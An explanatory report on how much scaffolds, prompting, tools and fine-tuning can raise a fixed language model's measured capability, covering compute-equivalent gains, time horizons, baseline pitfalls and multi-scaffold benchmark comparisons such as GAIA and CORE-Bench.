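# How Much Scaffolding and Elicitation Can Add to a Fixed AI Model

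## What is held fixed, what is added, and how a gain is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns from an enormous body of text, and the result is the *base model*. Post-training is further training, usually on much less data, that teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or carry out tasks. The developer then releases the model, and other people start building things around it.

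Much of what they build is *scaffold*, the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and a loop of actions. Engineers often call it a "harness". MIT researchers Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list parts including terminal access, search tools, rules for what stays in the model's context, planning prompts, calls to other models, and voting among several answers. An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that lets it use tools and choose its own next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

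A test score therefore depends on more than the model's weights. *Elicitation* is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between its measured score and what it could score with better elicitation. *Capability overhang* is ability that a model already has but no one has yet drawn out.

The size of that gap affects how much people can rely on tests done before release. If the gains available on existing models are bounded, new capability should arrive mainly with new models, and a careful test before release roughly shows what a model can do. If the gains are not bounded, a model already in circulation may become much more capable without retraining, and nobody can recall public weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises this possibility for open models. METR (2024), a research organisation that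 measures what AI agents can do, suggests that evaluators add a safety margin for enhancements that outsiders or the developer might find later.

### Two senses of "fixed"

People who ask how much one can add to "the same model" often merge two questions. One is how much a base model can gain if it can still be fine-tuned, or trained further on a modest amount of data. The other is how much a released model with *fixed weights* can gain from changes to what surrounds it.

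The widest term in the field is *post-training enhancement*, which means any technique, from a prompt to fine-tuning, that improves performance after pre-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sort these techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The data techniques change the weights, and so do several of the tool techniques, which train models to use a calculator or a browser, so "without expensive retraining" still allows some training. By contrast, every technique listed in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves the weights unchanged.

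The two questions can have opposite answers even for the same technique. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM models alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search. When the researchers only prompted the models, leaving their weights fixed, the two smaller ones did worse on a question-answering test with ReAct than with any of three rival methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 worked examples, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 8-billion-weight model using it did better than the 62-billion-weight model did with any prompting method.

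Whether fine-tuning should count depends on who can access the weights. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) considers fine-tuning relevant if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the developer's own staff can modify them. If the weights are secure, users can still improve performance through prompting and tooling, and METR thinks it is hard to put an upper bound on those gains too when many users are experimenting.

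Gains can also be double counted. A gain measured from the base model includes the effect of everything the developer did before release, especially instruction training. Someone who starts from the released model already has that gain and cannot add it again. Each result from here on is therefore labeled either *fine-tuning allowed* or *fixed weights*.

A model with fixed weights can still perform differently depending on how it is served. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that some providers cut answers short. In one case, a reasoning setting did not reach the provider correctly, so an OpenAI open-weight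 model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

### One small task through a ReAct loop

ReAct has since become the standard simple scaffold. Take a small repair job. A function should return the median of a list, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, and one test in the project's test suite fails. A ReAct agent might go about it like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the tools (say, a command line and a text editor) and an instruction to submit when finished.
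2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning, then an action: run the tests.
3. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output, including the failing test, to the text in front of the model.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next action. It opens the file, sees that the code always picks the upper of the two middle numbers, edits the line and runs the tests again.
5. The tests pass. The model calls a submit tool, and the loop ends.

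The reasoning in step 2 adds text that the model can use at the next step, but doesn't change the files. Yao and colleagues define a "thought" this way. The model's weights don't change during the run, and everything it has found out about the bug is in its context, the accumulated text.

A better prompt enters this loop at step 1, perhaps as an instruction to try lists of even and odd length before submitting. A new tool, such as a debugger or a documentation search, gives the model more actions to choose from at steps 2 and 4.

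The scaffold summarises the history when the context grows too long for the model to read at once. Fixing the median bug would never require this, but a job with hundreds of steps would. In the version of ReAct that UK AISI maintains in Inspect, its testing software, this "compaction" starts by default when the context is 90% full. The scaffold keeps the complete history and shows the model a shortened version.

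At step 5, the agent may be allowed several attempts. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes an option that sends each submission to the task's scorer and lets the model keep trying if the answer is wrong. This is reasonably realistic for a programmer with a test suite. But if the real user would have no scorer, the option gives the agent information that the user could not supply.

Attempts can also be independent, each starting afresh. *Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. If an agent fixes a given bug 75% of the time, three fresh attempts will include at least one success about 98% of the time. Anthropic calculates that all three will succeed only 42% of the time. The 98% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which requires a *verifier*. A verifier is whatever judges candidate answers, whether a test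 suite, a person, a second model or the model itself.

A scaffold can use a verifier during a task as well as at the end. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR (2026) uses alongside ReAct, an advisor plans before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. The scaffold executes only the top-rated one.

Scaffolding and elicitation use computation. The *inference budget* is the computation a model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The *plateau* is the point beyond which a larger budget no longer raises the score. A comparison between scaffolds may give different results at different budgets, so any reported result should state the budget.

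### Units of gain

The commonest unit is the percentage point. It is easy to read and easy to misread, because five points are not the same achievement everywhere on the scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they separate cases that points run together:

| | From 50% to 55% | From 94% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 5 | 5 |
| Odds before and after | 1.0 to 1.2 | 15.7 to 99 |
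| Odds multiply by | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 50 to 45 | 6 to 1 |

Someone with a hundred separate jobs gets five more of them done in either column, so percentage points are the right unit for that person. Someone who needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each independently and at these rates, goes from a 54% chance to a 90% chance in the right-hand column, but stays well under 1% in the left-hand column. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a measure with a ceiling, such as accuracy, often has a closely related measure without one, and that the same improvement can look small on the first and large on the second. For that reason, Gundlach and colleagues plot scores on a logit scale, the logarithm of the odds.

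*Cost at equal accuracy* compares how much two set-ups cost to reach the same score, so it captures gains that the score alone would miss. In the strongest cases, Gundlach and colleagues find that a scaffold reaches the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. This measure cannot be used when the weaker set-up never reaches the target score, however much is spent.

*Time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. It does not measure how long the agent runs. METR has people with the relevant skills do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In the paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the curve is

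$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ the agent's horizon, $\beta$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Written out, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so the horizon is a statement about odds in more intuitive clothes. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task. A task at 50% rises to 67%, while one at 94% rises only to 97%.

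The formula fits the data only roughly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The same multiple can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that raises a weak agent's horizon tenfold may therefore add less ability than one that doubles a strong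 agent's horizon.

The last unit is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ten points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten on a general-knowledge test, so Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

This unit is also distorted near the top of a scale, where the same gain in points can convert to far more compute. Fogelson and colleagues use a deliberately idealised model in which a task succeeds only if every token is correct, errors on different tokens are independent, and halving a small error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Their formula, applied to the table above, makes the step from 50% to 55% equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute and the step from 94% to 99% equivalent to more than 100,000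 times. The second figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that very large compute equivalents are suspect when they come from benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum.

### Every gain has a baseline

Whatever the unit, a gain is the difference between two set-ups, so a weak baseline makes it look larger. In the ReAct paper, the largest PaLM model, with its weights fixed, scored 27.4% on the question-answering test when prompted with ReAct. That was 1.7 points higher than with a prompt that allowed actions but no written reasoning (25.7%), but 1.3 points lower than with a plain prompt with neither (28.7%).

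Both of those baselines worked properly, but many do not. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which a small and general fix removes, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. For example, a failure is spurious when the scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions, but real when the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept. Suppose a baseline solves 40% of tasks and fails another 20% only because its prompt is cut off. A new scaffold that formats the prompt correctly scores 60%, and its designers report a 20-point gain that came entirely from fixing a bug. METR presents the distinction as informed guesswork that it has not tested, but such bugs are common enough. In its 2026 comparison of scaffolds, METR found scoring code that rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

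The best-documented case comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's team in December 2025, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with its weights unchanged throughout, scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected its grading, which had penalised tiny rounding differences and valid readings of vague questions, and dropped one task that had become impossible.

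Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, the new scaffold accounts for 36 points and the corrected grading for 17, though retellings tend to present the rise as a single jump. Measured in odds, the grading had the larger effect, multiplying the odds of success by about 5.4, compared with about 4.9 for the scaffold. Near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty tasks can affect the odds more than a real improvement in the agent does.

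An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored almost ten points higher in the old scaffold than in Claude Code, so the old scaffold was not simply bad. The team guesses that either Anthropic had tuned the newer models to its own scaffold, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. If the first guess is right, part of the "scaffold" gain came from training before release, and a fixed-weights comparison cannot separate that part from the effect of the scaffold itself.

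Developers can also inflate a gain by adjusting prompts and tools while watching the test score, because this fits the prompts and tools to the quirks of the test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest.

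UK AISI recommends comparing more complex agents against a plain ReAct loop, which it says can be surprisingly difficult to beat by hand-building an agent for a diverse set of tasks. A gain over a working ReAct agent, at the same inference budget and on tasks the designers had not seen, is much stronger evidence than a gain over a bare prompt.

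## Gains converted into equivalent training compute

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$, using that compute as efficiently as possible, and record its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement to a model with the same training compute and record the new score, $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute it would take to train a model that scores $p^*$ unaided.
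4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues trained no models themselves. They searched published papers for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound. If the small model fell just short, they used the ratio as a rough estimate. Where a paper covered at least three model sizes, they could also fit a curve $f$ of score against compute and read the answer off it:

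$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(P_E)}{C_E}$$

Here $P_E$ is the enhanced model's score and $C_E$ its training compute.

Most of the gains they found were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. The table gives seven of these gains, with at least one from each of their five classes of enhancement. One-time cost is the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute. Inference cost is a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

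| Technique | Class | Condition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a model learns to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Tools | Fine-tuning allowed | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT: GPT-3 learns to use a web browser | Tools | Fine-tuning allowed | Above 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | 1× |
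| Chain of thought: the prompt shows worked reasoning | Prompting | Fixed weights | Above 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10× |
| LATS: an agent searches a tree of possible actions | Scaffolding | Fixed weights | Above 10 on short programs | 0 | About 80× |
| Verification: a trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Choosing among solutions | Fine-tuning allowed | Above 26 on word problems | About 0.05% | 200× |
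| Minerva: PaLM trains on cleaned science papers, then submits its most common answer | Data, with majority voting | Fine-tuning allowed | Above 6 on two science and maths tests, above 2,000 on two harder ones | About 10% | Above 16× or 64× |
| InstructGPT: GPT-3 learns from human demonstrations and ratings | Data | Fine-tuning allowed | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | 1× |

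Only chain of thought and LATS leave the model's weights unchanged, and both require more compute at inference. The largest gains come from methods that retrain the model, mostly on data similar to the test, and developers now do much of that training before release.

### Toolformer and LATS worked through

Toolformer has 6.7 billion weights and builds on GPT-J, an open model that took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations to train. With its tools it beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations, so

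$$\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}} \approx 20.7$$

and Davidson and colleagues record a gain above 20. The fine-tuning was tiny by comparison. It ran through some 262 million tokens, at a cost of about $10^{19}$ operations, or less than a tenth of one per cent of the original training.

The gain is also limited to certain skills. On question answering, the largest model that Toolformer beat was OPT, which has 66 billion weights and used about seven times Toolformer's training compute, so the gain there is above 7. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, even though one of them was a translator, so the gain is 1. Twenty times the training compute would probably have improved all of these skills, as well as many that a calculator or calendar can't help with.

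The LATS figure is more relevant to a released model because it involved no retraining. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model propose several next steps, try them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but common estimates are $2\times10^{24}$ operations for GPT-3.5 and $2\times10^{25}$ for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-4 used 10 times as much training compute, so the gain from LATS is "above 10".

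That result depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a working paper by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, lists four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is at least 4.9 points above the first three and about level with the fourth. The improvement over unaided GPT-3.5 is clear whichever score one uses. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% unaided, 56.9% with ReAct, 68.1% with a scaffold that has it reflect on its errors, and 86.9% with LATS.

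LATS also uses far more computation on each problem. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it takes 80 times the inference of a single answer, based on up to eight levels of search, five candidates per level and two model calls per candidate. Lifland and colleagues put the figure at about 168 times, which the inventors of LATS confirmed to them.

Repeated sampling alone might have produced as large a gain. In Davidson and colleagues' own survey, a small version of the programming model AlphaCode with a million samples per problem beat a version with 100 times its training compute and a thousand samples. If a thousandfold increase in samples replaces a hundredfold increase in training compute, an 80-fold increase replaces about a 19-fold one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a similar rate for a mathematics benchmark, where ten times the samples matched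 about 5.9 times the training compute, so 80 times the samples would match about 30 times. The comparison can't show that tree search is useless, because it draws on other models and tests, and sampling only helps if something can pick out the right answer. But a gain of "above 10" is no evidence that the scaffold's design contributed anything beyond the extra compute it used.

An 80-fold increase in inference cost matters a lot to a company that serves millions of requests, but hardly at all to someone who wants a model to do one dangerous thing once, because a single run is still extremely cheap compared with training a model. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer in release decisions partly for this reason.

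### Why the individual figures are weak

A lower bound of this kind depends heavily on which models existed. Google's PaLM family came in three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, all trained on the same amount of text, so comparisons within the family can only give compute ratios of about 8, 9 or 67. Chain of thought scores "above 9" on several tests because 540 divided by 62 is about 9. Verification and few-shot prompting (showing the model a few solved examples) both score "above 26" because a small GPT-3 using either technique beat the largest GPT-3 without it, and the largest took about 26 times as much compute to train.

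When a benchmark yielded several valid comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest estimate. This is sensible for lower bounds, since the highest is the tightest, but it also favours estimates that are high by chance.

Fitted curves have a different weakness. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, LATS scored 71 and ReAct 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test, with ten times the training compute. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to

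$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

This figure comes from a line drawn through only two data points, so it depends heavily on the size of GPT-4's lead. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points, the same improvement would be equivalent to about 90 times the training compute. With a lead of 10 points, it would be about 8,000 times. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table. For Minerva on the MATH benchmark, a fitted line gives 1,200,000 times, and they say some of their fitted values seem implausibly high.

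A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because extra training compute barely improves the score. Even a modest enhancement then equals an enormous amount of compute. This is one reason the PaLM results make chain of thought look better than it is. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than it should have been for the compute used, which made it easier to beat.

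Davidson and colleagues checked this in an appendix with results from newer Anthropic models, which they expected to be less undertrained. They fitted a line between models of 52 and 175 billion weights on eight tests. On seven of them, chain of thought was worth between 1.2 and 2 times the training compute, with a median of 1.4. The tests were also less mathematical, so better training explains only part of the drop from 9.

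On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. That gain converted to 0.05 times the training compute, equivalent to losing 95% of it. The larger model had done worse unaided than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a better score converted into less compute. Davidson and colleagues call the number meaningless.

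Inventors of a technique also tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. Calculating a gain requires a comparison with a bigger unaided model, and they are more likely to include one when the comparison favors their technique. The published literature therefore over-represents large gains, and averaging many estimates doesn't remove the bias. Davidson and colleagues still think that their estimates are informative in aggregate, and that enhancements that need little compute can match a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. That seems fair for a well-chosen task, but the evidence doesn't support it for tasks in general.

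Summaries have tended to omit these limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that such methods improve capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training resources would, for less than 1% of the compute. In the original paper, five is a lower bound that most of the techniques exceed on the benchmarks where they help, and the 1% figure excludes inference compute.

### Tasks that no unaided model can do

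Sometimes $C'$ doesn't exist, because a model without a scaffold can't run code, browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, however long it has trained. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, or for an agent that planned and ran chemical syntheses. They had too little data to give figures for two other scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. As a result, scaffolding has the fewest estimates of any class, though it is the class that matters most for a model with fixed weights.

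*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments that trained "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model did inside one. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, but larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves that if $NL \not\subseteq TC^0$, a scaffold that carries out a search can compute things that are beyond any student restricted to a short chain of thought. The assumption means roughly that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every search problem that needs very little memory. On such tasks, $C'$ may have no finite value unless the larger model is also allowed a longer chain of thought.

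Even where the measure is defined, it can vary with model size. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer could barely use their tools. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally define the gain as how much less training compute an enhanced model needs to reach the same score. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. The 2023 figures therefore may not hold for a model trained with a thousand times more compute.

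### Why separate gains do not multiply

There are good reasons to expect that a system combining Toolformer (20x), chain of thought (9x), LATS (10x) and verification (26x) would gain far less than the product of their separate gains, which is 46,800x. Nobody has built such a system.

One reason not to multiply the four numbers together is that they come from different tests. Multiplying a factor of 20 on questions about dates by a factor of 10 on short programs doesn't give the gain on any actual task.

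Multiplying two gains can also overstate their combined effect when they fix the same failures. If a score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, multiplying the gains is the same as adding their points. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 word problems, 30 of them because of arithmetic mistakes. A calculator fixes those 30, and so does a verifier that catches bad arithmetic when used alone. Adding the two improvements predicts 60 fewer failures, but the model only had 40.

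AlphaCode provides some evidence on how techniques combine when fine-tuning is allowed. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion weights, and its solve rate at a thousand samples rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues used a comparison with a smaller model that had all six techniques to estimate that the full set was equivalent to increasing training compute about 6 times.

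The factor by which majority voting raises the compute-equivalent gain on one test is a poor guide to the factor on another. In the fitted estimates for the Minerva family of models, adding voting to the fine-tuned model multiplies the gain by about 700 on MATH, 36 on a set of university course problems, 2.4 on a multiple-choice science test and 1.2 on primary-school word problems.

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is itself the product of two gains. Fine-tuning on demonstrations was equivalent to more than 30 times the training compute, and further training on human ratings to more than 130 times on top of that. The second gain was measured from the first, so multiplying them doesn't count any overlap twice. But the second gain comes from a small model with both kinds of training beating a 175-billion-weight model with only the first. Multiplying the gains therefore assumes that demonstrations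 are still equivalent to a factor of 30 at 175 billion weights, which couldn't be tested because GPT-3 had no larger version. The score was also the rate at which people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training aimed to raise.

One result, however, shows no loss from combining techniques. Lifland and colleagues expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but they calculate that on HotpotQA ReAct alone added 9 points, LATS alone 39 and the two together 49. They convert this to a gain of about 1,800, using the same line through two points. The scores are better evidence than the conversion, and they suggest that some pairs of techniques correct different failures. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns overall but had too few studies that reported both separate and combined results to test this.

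### From a gain to years of compute growth

A factor of 10 is easier to picture as time. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{gain})}{\ln(\text{annual growth})}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The last column below shows the effect of that interval.

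| Estimate | Gain | Years at 5× a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, newer models (median of seven tests) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chain of thought, PaLM | 9 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| LATS on short programs | 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Toolformer on facts, maths and dates | 20 | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| InstructGPT at following instructions | 3,900 | 5.1 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| Minerva with voting on MATH, fitted line | 1,200,000 | 8.7 | 7.8 to 10.1 |

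The growth rate matters little compared with the uncertainty in the gains. Chain of thought is equivalent to ten weeks or sixteen months of growth in training compute, depending on which models and tests one relies on.

These years measure growth in compute, which is only one source of progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that the 5× trend describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.55× a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain equals more than five years of growth. A claim that a scaffold is "worth a year and a half" therefore needs to specify whether it means growth in the largest training runs, growth in the compute used for the best models, or overall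 progress in AI.

### The attempt to forecast a trend

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much an open or stolen model would improve as people kept inventing enhancements for it. They extended the 2023 list to October of that year, adjusted each gain to an imagined "average task", and guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones of the same class. For example, WebGPT had a gain of 20 for question answering, which they cut to 8 because it helps less on other tasks.

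To combine the five classes they sorted the class totals from largest to smallest, $C_0$ to $C_4$, and discounted each successive one:

$$\text{total} = C_0 \cdot C_1^{M} \cdot C_2^{M^2} \cdot C_3^{M^3} \cdot C_4^{M^4}$$

With $M = 1$ the gains from each class multiply in full, and with $M = 0$ only the best class counts. They set $M$ to 0.6, partly by intuition. The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year, which would outpace the growth of training compute.

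Other values of $M$ that they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, give between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 4 to 40 times. The combined total varies even more. Their final class totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 1,200 with $M = 0.3$, about 45,000 with 0.6 and about 2.4 million with 0.8. Multiplying all five totals together gives roughly 860 million.

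Lifland and colleagues also argue that there must be a limit to how much enhancements can improve a base model. They consider it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's gain there at less than 10,000. Their central setting gives a higher figure for the average task, which is a good reason to distrust the setting, the class totals or both.

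They acknowledge all of this and conclude mainly that the data are insufficient and that someone needs to run experiments. They also came to believe that the compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws", and recommend that later work mostly track raw performance instead.

The forecast is also hard to apply to a fixed model, because each gain comes from whatever model its inventors used that year, and the amount of inference used for enhancements generally rose over the period. A steady upward trend across such papers is compatible with sharply diminishing returns on any one model, as Lifland and colleagues recognise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold increase a year from post-training enhancements, which is below even the slowest of the SaferAI trends. The difference mainly shows how little is known about the rate.

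### Reasoning training and later estimates

The biggest addition to the 2023 list is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the value of this training by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for earlier models in the same family. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point.

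On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times the training compute. Estimates for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, across that test and two sets of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Several of the model pairings are guesses. The Anthropic estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and o3 may have started from a model other than GPT-4o.

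Reasoning training changes the weights, so this is a result with fine-tuning allowed. Part of the gain comes from the longer thinking that the training makes possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could separate the two effects, and it found that they contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, an even split of a factor of 10 is about 3.2 from each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

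The split between inference and reinforcement learning compute depends on how much each improves performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a calculation that the philosopher Toby Ord made from OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. He found that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

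Reasoning training helps with a wider range of tasks than a calculator does. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Gains were weak in areas such as writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken, and largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The choice of benchmarks probably makes the gains look broader than they are, because benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers.

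The factor of 10 has since become a standard figure, which Epoch AI and MIRI have both repeated without new measurements. Epoch AI used it to explain how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and noted that it is a rough estimate from limited data. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses it in an argument about regulation.

The newest estimate for scaffolds compares prices instead of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues convert their strongest case into roughly two years of model progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. They have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are improving or how much room for improvement is left.

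*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines a "publication elicitation gap" and measures it in 18,574 papers that evaluate language models on applied tasks such as medicine and law. The main measure is the capability score of the best model available at the time of a paper's tests, minus the score of the model tested. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave their own test dates and had a scored model. The gap compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much better the tested model could have done.

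Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any model with better prompts or tools. Their illustration multiplies several shortfalls to suggest that a poorly chosen set-up might show only 12% of frontier capability. The scaffolding factor, 0.53, also includes the effect of switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools factor includes the effect of switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. They flag both changes and warn that the factors are not really independent.

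In the audit, only 21.2% of full-text articles that tested a model capable of reasoning disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. For the rest, readers can't tell from the published record how much of a low score was due to the model and how much to its settings.

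## Comparisons of one model under different scaffolds

A compute-equivalent gain compares an enhanced model with a larger one. A more direct test is to run one released model, with its weights fixed, on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Researchers have published many such comparisons since 2025. Some find no difference beyond chance, while others find that one scaffold doubles or triples a model's score.

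### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds, having registered the hypotheses and the method of analysis in advance. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model had three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. The scaffolds were:

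- *ReAct*, in the version that comes with UK AISI's Inspect software.
- *Planner-actor-rater*, in which the model plays three roles. The planner writes the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- *Planner-then-executor*, in which the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffolds. A software fault ended some attempts early, so Starace analysed the data with and without those attempts.

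| Model | Level 1, all attempts | Level 1, without faulty attempts | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, without faulty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus on Level 2, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. This figure excludes attempts that ended because of a server fault. Midway through the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's own client software could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. These included 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater attempts on Level 2. The gap is 14 points if the excluded attempts count as failures, and also 14 points in a third analysis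 that keeps only the questions every model completed at least once in every scaffold.

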